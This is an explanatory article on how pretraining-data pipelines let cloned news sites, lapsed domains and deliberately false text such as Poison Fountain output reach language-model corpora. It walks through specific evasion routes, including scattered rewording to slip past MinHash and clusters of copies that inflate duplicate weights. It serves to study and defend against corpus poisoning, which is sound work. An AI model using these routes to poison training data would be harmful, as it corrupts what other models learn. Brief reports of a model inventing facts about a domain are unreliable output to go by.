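Searching for the entry anywhere in the address admits three of the four fakes. It blocks the other, the actual clone, only because "-news" splits the string, and shortening the entry to "northportcourier" would admit that one too. Comparing registrable domains gives the right answer in every row.

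On a blocklist, the same careless matching removes legitimate sites. A rule that blocks every address containing x.com also blocks netflix.com. RefinedWeb's builders searched addresses for banned words, which makes sense for adult sites because their names often describe their content. They still had to leave out short words that occur inside harmless ones such as "massachusetts". A publisher's name is a poor choice of banned word, since the publisher and its imitators both use it.

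### Trusted domains that carry someone else's text

An allowlist can contain only the right domains and still admit forgeries, because other people may be able to publish on an approved domain. The simplest case is a domain whose owner has left. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) studied how news sites treat AI crawlers, but its data also show how quickly a list of good sites goes out of date. The study took 3,369 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, considered reputable, and 710 that it considered sources of misinformation. By the time the researchers visited, 70 of the reputable sites (2.1%) had no working homepage. In another round of requests, about 3,450 sites across both groups answered, and the researchers found 18 more that answered normally but were no longer in operation. Some of these domains were for sale.

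Whoever buys a domain also takes over its place on every allowlist that still includes it. A builder can guard against this by storing the date they approved each domain and comparing it with the creation date in the registration record. If the domain was created after the approval, it has lapsed and someone has registered it again, so the software should suspend the entry until a person has looked at the site. A sale between owners usually leaves the creation date unchanged, so the software should also watch for new name servers, although publishers change those for ordinary reasons too.

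A publisher can also lose control of a forgotten subdomain while keeping the domain, if someone else obtains the hosting space that the subdomain still points to. A filter that allows every subdomain will admit the new holder's pages, and so will a check that compares only registrable domains. Only the publisher can fix this properly, by deleting the old DNS record. A builder can reduce the risk by allowing only the subdomains that carry news, such as www, but will then miss any that the publisher adds later. Otherwise, the builder has to record the subdomains seen in each crawl and review any that disappear and then return with different content.

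The owners of some trusted domains deliberately let other people publish there. Universities give staff and students personal pages, newspapers host readers' blogs, and many pages have comments. The domain may belong on the allowlist even if these sections don't. The builder can exclude them by path or subdomain if the site keeps them separate, but has to recheck the rules whenever the site's URLs change. Comments share a URL with the article above them, so the builder has to remove the comments during text extraction.

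Paid press releases are a harder version of the same problem. A newspaper may publish them in its usual layout, under a small label such as "sponsored" or "partner content". Text extraction can remove the label and make a company's claims look like the newspaper's reporting. The builder has to learn how each publisher labels paid material and check for the label before extracting the text, which is feasible for fifty newspapers but a lot of work for three thousand.

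On a compromised site, an intruder has added or changed pages without the owner's knowledge. The domain, certificate and registration date are all genuine, and the fake may look like any other article. It usually lasts only until the owner notices, so a corpus builder can fetch new articles again after a week or two and drop those that have disappeared, although this also loses articles that the publisher moved or withdrew for its own reasons. A search engine can't delay news that long. It can compare new pages with the publisher's sitemap, a file in which many sites list their pages, but an intruder with full access can edit that file too.

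### Publishers that refuse AI crawlers

An allowlist is also of limited use if its sites refuse to be crawled. Sites use a text file called robots.txt to tell each crawler which pages it may visit, though compliance is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues collected these files in 2025 and looked for rules about 63 AI crawlers. Among sites that had a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 such crawlers, compared with 0.77 for misinformation sites.

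The gap had opened quickly. The share of reputable sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, to 50% by January 2024. Publishers also respond to how a crawler behaves. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites withdrew the partial access they had allowed it.

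For open corpora, the most important of these crawlers is CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites' files barred it, against 3.1% of the misinformation sites' files. Counting the sites without a file as open, CCBot could visit about 53% of the working reputable sites and 98% of the working misinformation sites. The study's lists started with 3,299 working reputable sites and 672 working misinformation sites, or 4.9 to one. After a compliant crawl, the ratio would be about

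4.9 × 0.53 / 0.98 ≈ 2.7

The ratio of 4.9 depends on which sites Media Bias/Fact Check chooses to rate, so it doesn't describe the web as a whole. The change in the ratio is more informative, because following robots.txt would remove nearly half of the reputable sites and almost none of the others, whatever the starting mixture. Only 4.8% of reputable sites barred CCBot in September 2023, so text from older snapshots is less affected, and the shift away from reputable sites will be greatest for recent events.

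Part of this gap may disappear in practice, because some sites block crawlers without saying so in robots.txt. When the researchers requested each homepage under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused the request, though over 40% of the reputable sites barred ClaudeBot in their robots.txt files. The study didn't check whether real crawlers obey these files, and it couldn't see which sites ended up in any company's training data. Its lists also cover mainly English-language sites that people had rated as news sources, and they wouldn't include a new clone.

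Impersonators have good reason to allow AI crawlers more readily than the average misinformation site does, and the 37 sites in NPR's investigation did. If the Courier blocks CCBot and its clone doesn't, a crawler that follows both sites' rules can collect the two hundred copied articles only from the clone. The Courier's reporting then enters the corpus under the forger's address, next to the bridge story, with no genuine copy to compare it with.

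An allowlist keeps misinformation sites out, but it doesn't provide access to reputable sites that block crawlers. If a builder allowed only the 3,299 working reputable sites and obeyed their robots.txt files, a crawler with the same access as CCBot could collect text from only about 1,760 of them.

Licences can restore some of the missing text, but 1,908 reputable sites in the study barred at least one AI crawler, so a hundred single-site agreements would cover only about 5% of them. Deals with large newspaper groups would go further, because one agreement can cover dozens of titles. The three most restrictive sites in the study each barred 54 crawlers, and all three belong to regional American newspapers. A search system lacks text from papers like these when its only source on a question is an invented local newspaper.

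A licence also normally covers only its buyer. A large AI company can pay for articles and train on them privately, but the builders of an open corpus publish their data, and few newspapers would sell them the right to give the articles away. These builders will therefore depend most on text that the remaining sites let them use, and they have the least money to check it.

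## Removing copies without keeping the fake

Deduplication finds many cloned sites because they consist mostly of copied articles. But builders designed it to save computing time and to stop models from memorising repeated text, and neither purpose depends on which copy survives. Most pipelines therefore keep one copy without checking who published it.

### Exact matching and MinHash

The method that needs the least computation hashes each document's extracted text and keeps one document per hash. It misses a cloned article if the extracted text includes even a different footer.

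MinHash finds near-copies. It treats a document as a set of overlapping word sequences, usually five words long. "The harbour bridge passed its inspection" has six words and therefore two such sequences. The Jaccard similarity of documents A and B is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in both together:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Nobody could compare every pair in a corpus of billions, so the software takes a shortcut:

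1. A hash function turns every sequence in a document into a number, and the software keeps only the smallest. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s, because any sequence in the combined set is equally likely to produce it, and the documents agree only if they share that sequence.
2. The software repeats this with many hash functions, which gives each document a list of numbers.
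3. It cuts the list into b bands of r numbers each. Two documents match if all the numbers agree in at least one band.

All r numbers in a band agree with probability s^r, so the chance of a match is

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used five-word sequences, with b = 14 and r = 8, to catch documents that are at least 75% similar. The table compares these settings with those of two other corpora.

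| Similarity s | FineWeb, 14 bands of 8 | Olmo 3, 26 bands of 11 | RefinedWeb, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.2% | 0.01% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 0.88 | 99.8% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

RefinedWeb's 9,000 hashes give a sharper cutoff than FineWeb's 112, but they take far more computation and storage. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes 20 bands of 450 hashes, but with those settings MinHash would miss four out of five pairs that are 99% similar. The table therefore follows Penedo and colleagues, who give 450 bands of 20.

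### Two clones of one article

Suppose the Northport Courier publishes a 500-word report that the harbour bridge has passed its inspection. The report contains 496 five-word sequences. One forger copies it and inserts a 60-word paragraph claiming that the port authority forged the results. This padded clone has 556 sequences. The insertion breaks four of the original sequences, so the two versions share 492:

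s = 492 / (496 + 556 − 492) ≈ 0.88

With FineWeb's settings, they match 99.8% of the time.

Another forger changes 50 words scattered through the report, including "passed". Each word belongs to five sequences, so changes at least five words apart spoil 250 of them and leave 246:

s = 246 / (496 + 496 − 246) ≈ 0.33

This reworded clone has about a 0.2% chance of matching the original, even though 450 of its 500 words are the Courier's. MinHash measures how many word sequences stay intact, and scattered changes break many more of them than consecutive changes do. If the 50 changed words had been consecutive, the similarity would have been 0.80 and the chance of a match 93%.

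Shorter sequences would help a little. With three-word sequences, the reworded clone's similarity rises to 0.54 and its chance of a match to 9%, but unrelated documents also share more three-word sequences. Longer sequences make the clone harder to match. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) used sequences of 13 tokens and reported that MinHash captured lightly paraphrased text. With sequences that long, MinHash would miss this clone if the changes were evenly spaced, because every run of 13 words would include at least one changed word and the similarity would be zero.

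The software reliably finds the padded clone, but the match is symmetrical, so the calculation can't distinguish the original from the forgery. The 560-word version could be a forgery with a paragraph added, or the original, which someone copied with a paragraph removed.

### Which copy the pipeline keeps

Penedo and colleagues randomly keep one document from each cluster of duplicates. If a cluster contains only the Courier's report and the padded clone, each has an even chance of being kept. With ten clones, the Courier's chance falls to one in eleven, so random selection favours whoever publishes the most copies.

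Other builders prefer recent text. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) prioritizes the newest Common Crawl releases, and *RedPajama* (2024) deduplicates from the newest snapshot back to the oldest. For near-copies, Ettinger and colleagues also keep the version with the latest crawl date. Keeping the latest version makes sense for honest publishers, who correct their articles after publication. But it is a bad rule if the Courier has started blocking crawlers, because every recent copy of its older articles then comes from somebody else.

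Gowtham and colleagues chose a Bloom filter, which in effect keeps the first copy processed. The filter is a long row of bits, all starting at zero. Each word sequence sets several bits to one, and if all the bits for a new sequence are already set, the software counts that sequence as a repeat. It removes a document when enough of its paragraphs consist mostly of repeats. If the software processes the clone first, it keeps the clone and removes the Courier's report.

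The Bloom filter also stores no documents, so an auditor can't use it to find which earlier page a deleted one repeated. On benchmarks, the best Bloom filter scored 49.22 and a combination of exact, substring and MinHash matching scored 49.15. That difference is negligible, so the lack of a record is a good reason to choose MinHash.

If a builder instead kept the longest copy, they would keep the padded clone. Keeping the copy with the highest score from a quality classifier would be close to choosing at random, because the versions share nearly all their sentences and a fluent false paragraph may not lower the score.

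| Rule | Courier's report or padded clone | If only the clone is in the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Random (FineWeb) | Either | Clone |
| Latest crawl date (Olmo 3, near-copies) | Whichever the crawler fetched last | Clone |
| First processed (Bloom filter) | Depends on the order of the files | Clone |
| Longest | Clone | Clone |
| Highest classifier score | Nearly a coin toss | Clone |
| Verified domain | Courier's report | Clone, unless the rule can reject the whole cluster |

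None of the rules these builders describe prefers the original publisher.

### Preferring the original publisher

A verified-domain rule needs the dated list of publishers' domains and software that identifies which publisher each copy is attributed to. It also has to apply during exact matching, because an arbitrary choice at that stage could delete the Courier's page. Agency reports need an exception, since a hundred newspapers may legitimately print the same Reuters story on domains that don't belong to Reuters. For these reports, keeping a copy from any verified newspaper would be enough.

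For publishers missing from the list, a builder could keep the copy with the earliest reliable date. The date printed on the page isn't reliable, because the forger writes it. Common Crawl's record of when it fetched a page is much better, but the crawler may have reached the clone first. A signed time-stamp or a saved copy of the publisher's feed would be stronger evidence where one exists. Keeping the earliest copy also preserves mistakes that the publisher later corrected, so it is safer to use the dates to identify the likely publisher, then keep that publisher's latest version.

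Neither rule works if the original isn't in the crawl, which will be common because nearly half of reputable news sites bar Common Crawl's crawler. The clone may then be the only copy, and so the earliest. The builder therefore needs a way to reject every copy. If every page in a cluster is presented as the Courier's but none is on a Courier domain, the software should drop them all or hold them for review. This will lose some genuine articles that survive only in archives.

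A publisher that won't share its text might still agree to supply MinHash signatures. With FineWeb's settings, each article's signature is 112 numbers. A builder could use these to recognise close copies, and they would reveal little of the article. The publisher and the builder would have to use the same extraction software and hash functions.

### The three stages in Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 pipeline uses exact matching, MinHash and a search for repeated passages, in that order.

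| Stage | How it works | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Compares text hashes within each snapshot, then across all of them, and keeps an arbitrary copy | 12.8 billion of 38.7 billion |
| MinHash | Finds near-copies, checks their actual similarity, and keeps the latest by crawl date | 9.8 billion |
| Substring | Cuts passages of 500 bytes or more that occur repeatedly | 9.7 billion, with 14% less text |

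Exact matching covers the whole corpus. For MinHash, Ettinger and colleagues divided the remaining documents into 32 separate portions, called shards, and deduplicated each one independently, so the software never compares near-copies in different shards. If documents are assigned to shards at random, the Courier's report and the padded clone have a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same shard. If they are, MinHash has a 99.9% chance of matching them, so its overall chance of catching the clone is about 3%.

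Other pipelines have similar gaps. RefinedWeb's builders split Common Crawl into 100 parts, and Penedo and colleagues deduplicate each snapshot separately, so an article that stays online can survive once per snapshot. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that builders also commonly run substring matching one shard at a time, which misses duplicates in other shards. When deduplication never compares the two versions, both the Courier's report and the false paragraph stay in the data.

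The substring stage might still remove it. This stage uses suffix arrays, which are sorted indexes that group repeated passages together. When a stretch of text begins and ends with repeated passages and is at least 80% repeated, the software cuts the whole stretch. The Courier's report is roughly 3,000 bytes long and the false paragraph about 360, so 89% of the clone is repeated text. If the false paragraph is in the middle, the software would cut it along with the text around it. This works only if both versions are in the same one of the 56 or so shards used at this stage, and if the software keeps the Courier's copy of the shared text. If it keeps the clone's copy instead, it cuts the genuine report.

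### Duplicate counts as a sign of quality

Ettinger and colleagues assume that a higher duplicate count is a weak sign of a better document, but they discard the counts and use a quality classifier to decide which documents to repeat.

The premise comes from *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), which used several methods to select 138 billion tokens from the much larger DCLM-baseline corpus and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. MMLU, in the last column, is a test made up of exam questions.

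| Selection | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| All duplicates removed, then a random sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Only documents with at least seven duplicates, one copy each | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Documents with the highest counts, one copy each | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Documents ranked by the worse of their count and classifier score, one copy each | 46.1 | 46.0 |

A document with many copies has more chances to enter a random sample. Removing duplicates first takes away that advantage and lowers the scores, which supports the premise. But choosing the documents with the highest counts did no better than ignoring counts, though the two rows have identical scores, so one may be a copying error. The best selection combined counts with a classifier, but the comparison doesn't include the classifier alone, so it is unclear how much the counts contributed. DCLM-baseline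 contains only the tenth of a larger corpus that a classifier had scored highest, so the experiment shows how copying relates to quality only among documents that already look good.

The relationship is less straightforward in less strictly filtered text. *FineWeb2* measured how often its quality filters removed documents with each number of copies. In French, the filters removed an above-average share of both the documents with no duplicates and those with the most. Most other languages it checked had a similar pattern.

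The most-copied text can be junk. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a notice telling visitors to register before logging in appears 1.8 million times in the OSCAR corpus. The AI company Zyphra found a cluster of nearly a million low-quality pages in DCLM, apparently advertising, with questions and answers about whether particular websites were safe.

None of these studies tested whether a network could exploit the counts by planting copies, so the arguments on both sides are inferences. A high count is informative if many people independently thought a text worth copying. A story printed word for word on Dougan's 171 sites would look as though 171 editors had chosen it. Under the weights that *FineWeb2* reports for another corpus, TxT360, documents with 101 to 1,000 copies appear eight times in the training data, so that story would appear eight times, while a true report that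 only the Courier ran would appear once.

By contrast, a pipeline that discards the counts gives copied pages no extra weight, and exact matching reduces word-for-word copies to a single document. *FineWeb2* also uses safer weights than TxT360. It repeats documents ten times if they belong to the cluster size that its filters removed least often, and includes them only once if the filters removed that size more often than average. The largest clusters get no extra weight, but a network of 171 sites has far fewer than a million pages and might fall in the favoured range. MinHash would miss most of the rewritten versions common on Dougan's sites, so each would have a count of one, but all of them would remain in the corpus.

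Incomplete deduplication seems to be the greater danger in Olmo 3. Suppose 171 sites carry the same story with slightly different footers. If the pages are split randomly among 32 shards, nearly every shard would contain at least one copy, so about 32 copies would survive MinHash. Around 25 of those would keep their full text through the substring stage, and sampling could then repeat each one up to seven times.

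### Matching by meaning

To find the reworded clone, a builder has to compare meaning. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and usually much lower for unrelated texts. The builder sets a threshold, perhaps 0.95, and treats pairs above it as copies. To avoid comparing every pair, the software first sorts the vectors into groups of neighbours and compares only within each group.

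The reworded clone would probably score above the threshold, but so might pages that aren't copies. The Northport Lantern's own report on the inspection has the same subject, names and figures as the Courier's, and merging the two would delete an independent account. Embeddings also tend to represent a text's subject better than its negations, so "the bridge passed" and "the bridge failed" can have very similar vectors. A fact-check that repeats the forged story to refute it might be merged with the forgery, and the pipeline could keep either one.

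Even a low error rate produces many false matches. A collection of 10,000 news articles contains about 50 million pairs. If the software wrongly matches 0.1% of them, that makes 50,000 false matches, or an average of ten per article. Many pipelines also count A, B and C as copies of one another if A matches B and B matches C. With this many false matches, that rule could join nearly the whole collection into one cluster, and the pipeline would keep only one article from it.

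Using these matches to flag pages for review is therefore safer than deleting the pages automatically. If one page in a pair is on a verified publisher's domain, ordinary text comparison can list the words that differ. A changed name or number, or an added or missing "not", in an otherwise identical article is strong evidence of forgery, because two reporters' articles on the same event will differ in almost every sentence.

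Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle. Vectors of 384 four-byte numbers for each of the 9.7 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 pool would take about 15 terabytes. Running the embedding model on every document would cost much more, so a builder would do better to restrict it to pages that name a known publisher. Many small embedding models also process only the first few hundred words of a document, so they would miss a lie near the end of a long article.

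### Finding linked sites through their copies

Pipelines usually find clusters of copies only to delete them, but the clusters also show which sites publish the same text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* notes that MinHash is especially good at finding templated documents, including filler text written for search engines and repeated across websites. An auditor can group these matches by domain to get a list of sites to investigate together.

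Comparing the share of each site's articles that also appear on the other can help identify which site copied. Of the 201 articles on the Courier's original clone, 200 (99.5%) also appear on the Courier's site. If the Courier has published 20,000 articles, only 1% of them appear on the clone. This suggests that the clone copied the Courier, though a small paper that prints mostly agency reports would show a similar pattern.

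For invented outlets, an auditor has to look for groups of sites that share articles with one another and hardly anyone else. An article found on only two sites is much better evidence of a link than an agency report found on 500. The auditor can allow for this by dividing each shared article's weight by the number of sites that carry it. Legitimate newspaper groups will still score highly, just as they stand out in registration records.

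Sharding hides most of this evidence. If the clone's 200 copied articles differ slightly from the originals and the crawl is split randomly into 32 shards, only about six copies will land in the same shard as their originals. The auditor should run MinHash separately on the news pages, without sharding them, which is feasible because they are a small part of the crawl.

The separate run has to include the pages that exact matching removed, because word-for-word copies are often the clearest link between two sites. *FineWeb2* stores the original size of each near-duplicate cluster with the document it keeps. That number is enough to decide how often to repeat the document, but an auditor needs the address of every copy to tell whether 171 copies came from 171 newspapers or from one man's network.

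## Scoring the quality of a source

After deduplication, the Olmo 3 pipeline scores each document's quality from its text alone. This favours the clone of the Northport Courier, because nearly all of the clone's text is copied from the Courier.

### How a quality classifier works

A builder trains a classifier on two collections, one of text chosen as good and one of ordinary web pages. Many pipelines use fastText, a program simple enough to score billions of pages without expensive processors. In effect, it learns a number for every word, which is higher if the word is typical of the good collection. It averages these numbers over the N words of a document and converts the average into a probability:

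z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N) / N

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Many versions also count short phrases, so word order matters a little.

A high score means only that the text resembles the chosen examples. For DCLM-baseline, these were mostly answers to instructions and popular explanations from a Reddit forum, so pages that read like a helpful answer score well. To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model rate about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher.

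If text extraction produces the same text from the Courier and its clone, the two hundred copied articles score exactly the same as the originals. Adding a lie barely changes this. Suppose the Courier's 500-word report on the bridge inspection has z = 2, or a probability of 88%. If a forger adds 60 false words in the same newspaper style, the score stays about the same. Even if the added words read like poor web text, with z = −1, the whole article would have

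z = (500 × 2 − 60 × 1) / 560 ≈ 1.68

or 84%. Changing "passed" to "failed" replaces one number out of 500. A builder could set the threshold high enough to exclude the forged versions, but it would exclude much of the Courier's own reporting too.

### Filters tested on false text

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested pipelines on text with deliberate errors. Much of it came from Poison Fountain, a service for website owners who object to AI crawlers. The owners forward a crawler's request to the service, which returns newly generated text or code containing mistakes. One response was a fluent report of a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

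The researchers collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, and three people checked a sample. Of the 158 text documents in the sample, 110 (69.6%) contained a false claim, broken logic or another defect. The researchers then ran reconstructions of three text pipelines on Poison Fountain's output and several other kinds of text. Two of those other kinds came from crawler tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. Nepenthes generates nonsense by chaining together words that often follow one another, while Iocaine produces little more than titles and links.

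| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM-baseline's 0.1% for Poison Fountain is no evidence that it can recognise falsehood, because it removed almost everything, including nearly 99% of the pages that FineWeb's builders had kept (last row). Most of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed failed a single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter. Much of Poison Fountain's output looks like technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removed genuine documentation even more often.

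The results for code are clearer. StarCoder2, a pipeline for source code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. In the checked sample, 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code was defective before filtering and 65.2% after.

Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the page format of another tarpit and changed one property at a time. Changing only the punctuation cut the share that FineWeb kept from 91.9% to 16.4%, though the text was equally meaningless in both versions. They also found a Nepenthes page in the released FineWeb corpus, so at least one page of tarpit output has passed the real pipeline. The page included a sentence about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

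Learned classifiers did no better than rules on fluent errors. Used alone, DCLM-baseline's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave Poison Fountain text an average score of 1.21 and FineWeb pages 1.14. The difference between these averages matters less because both are far below 3, and a builder using a threshold of 3 would probably drop most of both.

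Zhang and colleagues tried using language models instead of human checkers to look for errors, but the six models they tested agreed poorly with the humans. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human checkers was between 0.16 and 0.57, while the checkers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

Poison Fountain doesn't pose as a publisher, so these tests measure how filters handle false text, not impersonation. In any pipeline that keeps newspaper articles, a cloned newspaper should get past the filters more often than Poison Fountain, because it has the format they accept.

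### Ratings by people

A builder can score the domain instead of the text. NewsGuard's analysts give each news site up to 100 points across nine criteria, such as whether it corrects its errors and discloses its owner. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates a site's political bias and factual reporting, then labels its overall credibility low, medium or high.

The two sets of ratings largely agree. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Lin and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.81 between them. Squaring this gives about 0.66, so one set accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variation in the other. This is good evidence that both measure something real, but only for sites that both have rated.

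Coverage is the bigger weakness. Lin and colleagues combined six sets of expert ratings into one list of 11,520 domains. One month of Common Crawl has about 50 million domains, so the list covers around one in 4,000. It includes most heavily read sites, but probably few papers as small as the Courier.

A rating belongs to a domain, so a clone of a newspaper's site at a new address has none. The clone gets the real newspaper's rating only if a pipeline looks up the name on the masthead instead of the registrable domain. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which tests a search system that favours reliable sources, leaves this danger for future work and suggests that a harder test should let an adversary attach a high-reliability label to misleading content. Someone who buys a lapsed domain also gets its rating until the raters notice. The owner of an invented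 outlet would have to persuade an analyst that it is reliable. A corrections policy and a list of staff are easy to write, but the analyst may try to contact the staff.

### Combined signals in CRED-1

Rating sites by hand is slow, so Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *CRED-1*, used public data to calculate scores from 0 to 1 for 2,672 domains. They started with two lists of unreliable sites, OpenSources.co and Iffy.news, and added each domain's age, its popularity, the number of its claims that fact-checkers had reviewed, and whether Google had flagged it for malware or phishing.

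The site's category on the original lists has a weight of 0.50, and its Iffy.news rating and fact-check count have 0.15 each. Age and popularity have 0.05 each, so even a very old and popular domain gains at most 0.10 from them. An imitator would therefore gain little by buying an old domain or faking traffic. Anyone who reuses the score should work from the published code, because the printed description is slightly inconsistent. The weights total 0.90 rather than 1, and the fact-check formula gives 1.0 for a site with one reviewed claim, whereas the text gives 0.82.

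Loth and colleagues report no comparison with other ratings. Even high agreement with MBFC would prove little, because Iffy.news takes its ratings from MBFC and supplied 2,040 of the domains.

The median site in CRED-1 was 14 years old, and Google had flagged only two of the 2,672 as dangerous. A filter that looks for new or malicious domains would miss most established misinformation sites. The data can't show that new domains are safe, because someone has to notice a site before it appears on a list, and the youngest domain with a known age was almost a year old. The month-old clone of the Courier would not be in the data. Loth and colleagues warn that users should treat a domain missing from the list as unknown, not as reliable.

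### Links from other sites

Links cover far more domains than ratings do, and an imitator can't simply copy them, because other people's sites have to provide them. Common Crawl publishes rankings of domains based on two measures of their position in the web's link graph, the map of which sites link to which. One is harmonic centrality:

H(v) = Σ 1 / d(u, v)

Here d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that lead from domain u to domain v, and the sum covers every domain that can reach v. Suppose 171 fake newspapers all link to one another and nobody else links to them. Each has a score of 170, which is tiny on this scale. If one of them then gets a link from a popular site that ten million domains can reach in two steps, those domains can reach the fake in three, which adds about 3.3 million to its score. The other 170 are one step further away and gain about 2.5 million each.

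Fake sites that link to each other therefore can't raise their own rank much, but a single careless link from an outside site can raise the rank of all of them. PageRank, the other measure, divides a site's influence among all the sites it links to, so one link among thousands counts for much less. With either measure, a builder would do well to ignore links in comments and user profiles, since the site's owner didn't choose them. A lapsed domain keeps its incoming links, so whoever buys it also gets its rank.

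A popular site isn't necessarily accurate, so a builder also needs to know how well links predict credibility. For *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) built monthly link graphs from Common Crawl, each with more than 40 million domains and a billion links. They trained models to predict the combined expert ratings, which run from 0 to 1. The table gives the models' average error for December 2024.

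| What the model used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the same guess for every domain | 0.167 |
| The domain name, judged by GPT-5-mini | 0.162 |
| Simple link statistics | 0.145 |
| The link graph | 0.128 |
| The site's text | 0.118 |
| Text and link graph | 0.111 |
| Text and link graph over three months | 0.107 |

Links help, but the best model's error was only about a third lower than the error from guessing the same number every time. At worst, it misjudged a site by 0.515, about half the scale. The domain name was almost no help to GPT-5-mini. That model also refused to rate at least a fifth of the domains, mostly because it had too little information about them, although web search reduced the refusals to about 5%.

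Kondrup and colleagues also trained models to classify domains as credible or not, and the best was right 85% of the time. More than 90% of the labels for this task came from collections of phishing and legitimate addresses, so the result mainly reflects how well the model detects phishing. A model trained only on the misinformation labels was right 47.1% of the time on the full test set, which is less often than random guessing would be.

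Link scores also go out of date quickly. Only 19% of the links appeared in all three months from October to December 2024. A model that used only the October links was right 73.0% of the time in October but 47.5% in November, while one that also used text stayed at about 81%. Builders would have to retrain a links-only model every month. The experiments used links as the crawler found them, so the results don't show how well the models would work if someone planted links on purpose.

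By default, the software also drops domains with fewer than three links. This saves computation and removes pages that few people would search for, but it drops new newspapers as well as new clones.

### Scoring a domain with no history

Ratings and links both depend on a site's past. Eldifrawi and colleagues instead tried to judge a site from its articles alone. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 domains, 100 from each of MBFC's three credibility levels. With the domain name hidden, they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, assess whether each article was accurate (using evidence from a Google search), whether it was politically biased or propagandistic, and whether its headline was honest.

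The software calculated the share of each site's articles that fell into each class and used a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the MBFC rating. Recent articles counted for more. An article from year y had the weight

w = 1 / (latest year − y + 1)

so for a site with new articles from 2026, one from 2025 counted half as much. The method predicted the right level for 88.4% of domains, compared with 83.4% without these weights. GPT-5.5, which received the domain name and up to five articles, managed 58.9%.

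To test the method on new content, the researchers set aside 60 domains whose articles were all newer than Llama 3.3. The method was right for 55 of them (92%), while GPT-5.5, relying on its own knowledge, scored 55.7%. With so few domains, the method's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. Only 30 of the domains were themselves new, and the other 30 were established sites with new articles.

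Weighting articles by date can't help score a site in its first calendar year either, because all of its articles then have a weight of 1. The reliable finding is that accuracy and propaganda in the articles predicted MBFC's ratings well, while page design added nothing.

All the errors the researchers analysed in one round of testing were on domains with fewer than eight articles. Their data had a single article from Fox News, which was accurate and neutral, so the method rated the site as highly credible, while Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) gives it a low rating.

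The fake Courier would score very well under this method, because 200 of its 201 articles (99.5%) are accurate. If the builder checked eight articles chosen at random, the chance of including the bridge story would be only 4%. Even if the software checked that story, it might find no evidence against it, since nobody else has written about the allegation. Judging a site by its average article works much better for sites that regularly publish false articles.

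### Trusting a name, or trusting nobody

Eldifrawi and colleagues also asked models to rate domains that were new to the models. MBFC gives witneygazette.com high credibility, but Llama 3.3 rated it medium. Llama's stated reason was that the name suggested a local news site for Witney, in Oxfordshire, with a fairly narrow scope. The researchers say this guess about the site was wrong. If anything, the name lowered Llama's rating, so this case doesn't show that a local-sounding name leads models to rate a site higher.

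MBFC gives migrationcenter.co.uk low credibility, but Llama rated it medium because the name suggested expertise in immigration. Google's Gemma 3 27B invented a Californian charity with a published address, board members and a four-star rating for gooddaytemple.com, which MBFC also rates low. Llama gave that site a low rating, but only because it had no information about it. These are isolated examples, but they show why a builder shouldn't use a model's unaided opinion as a score for an unfamiliar domain.

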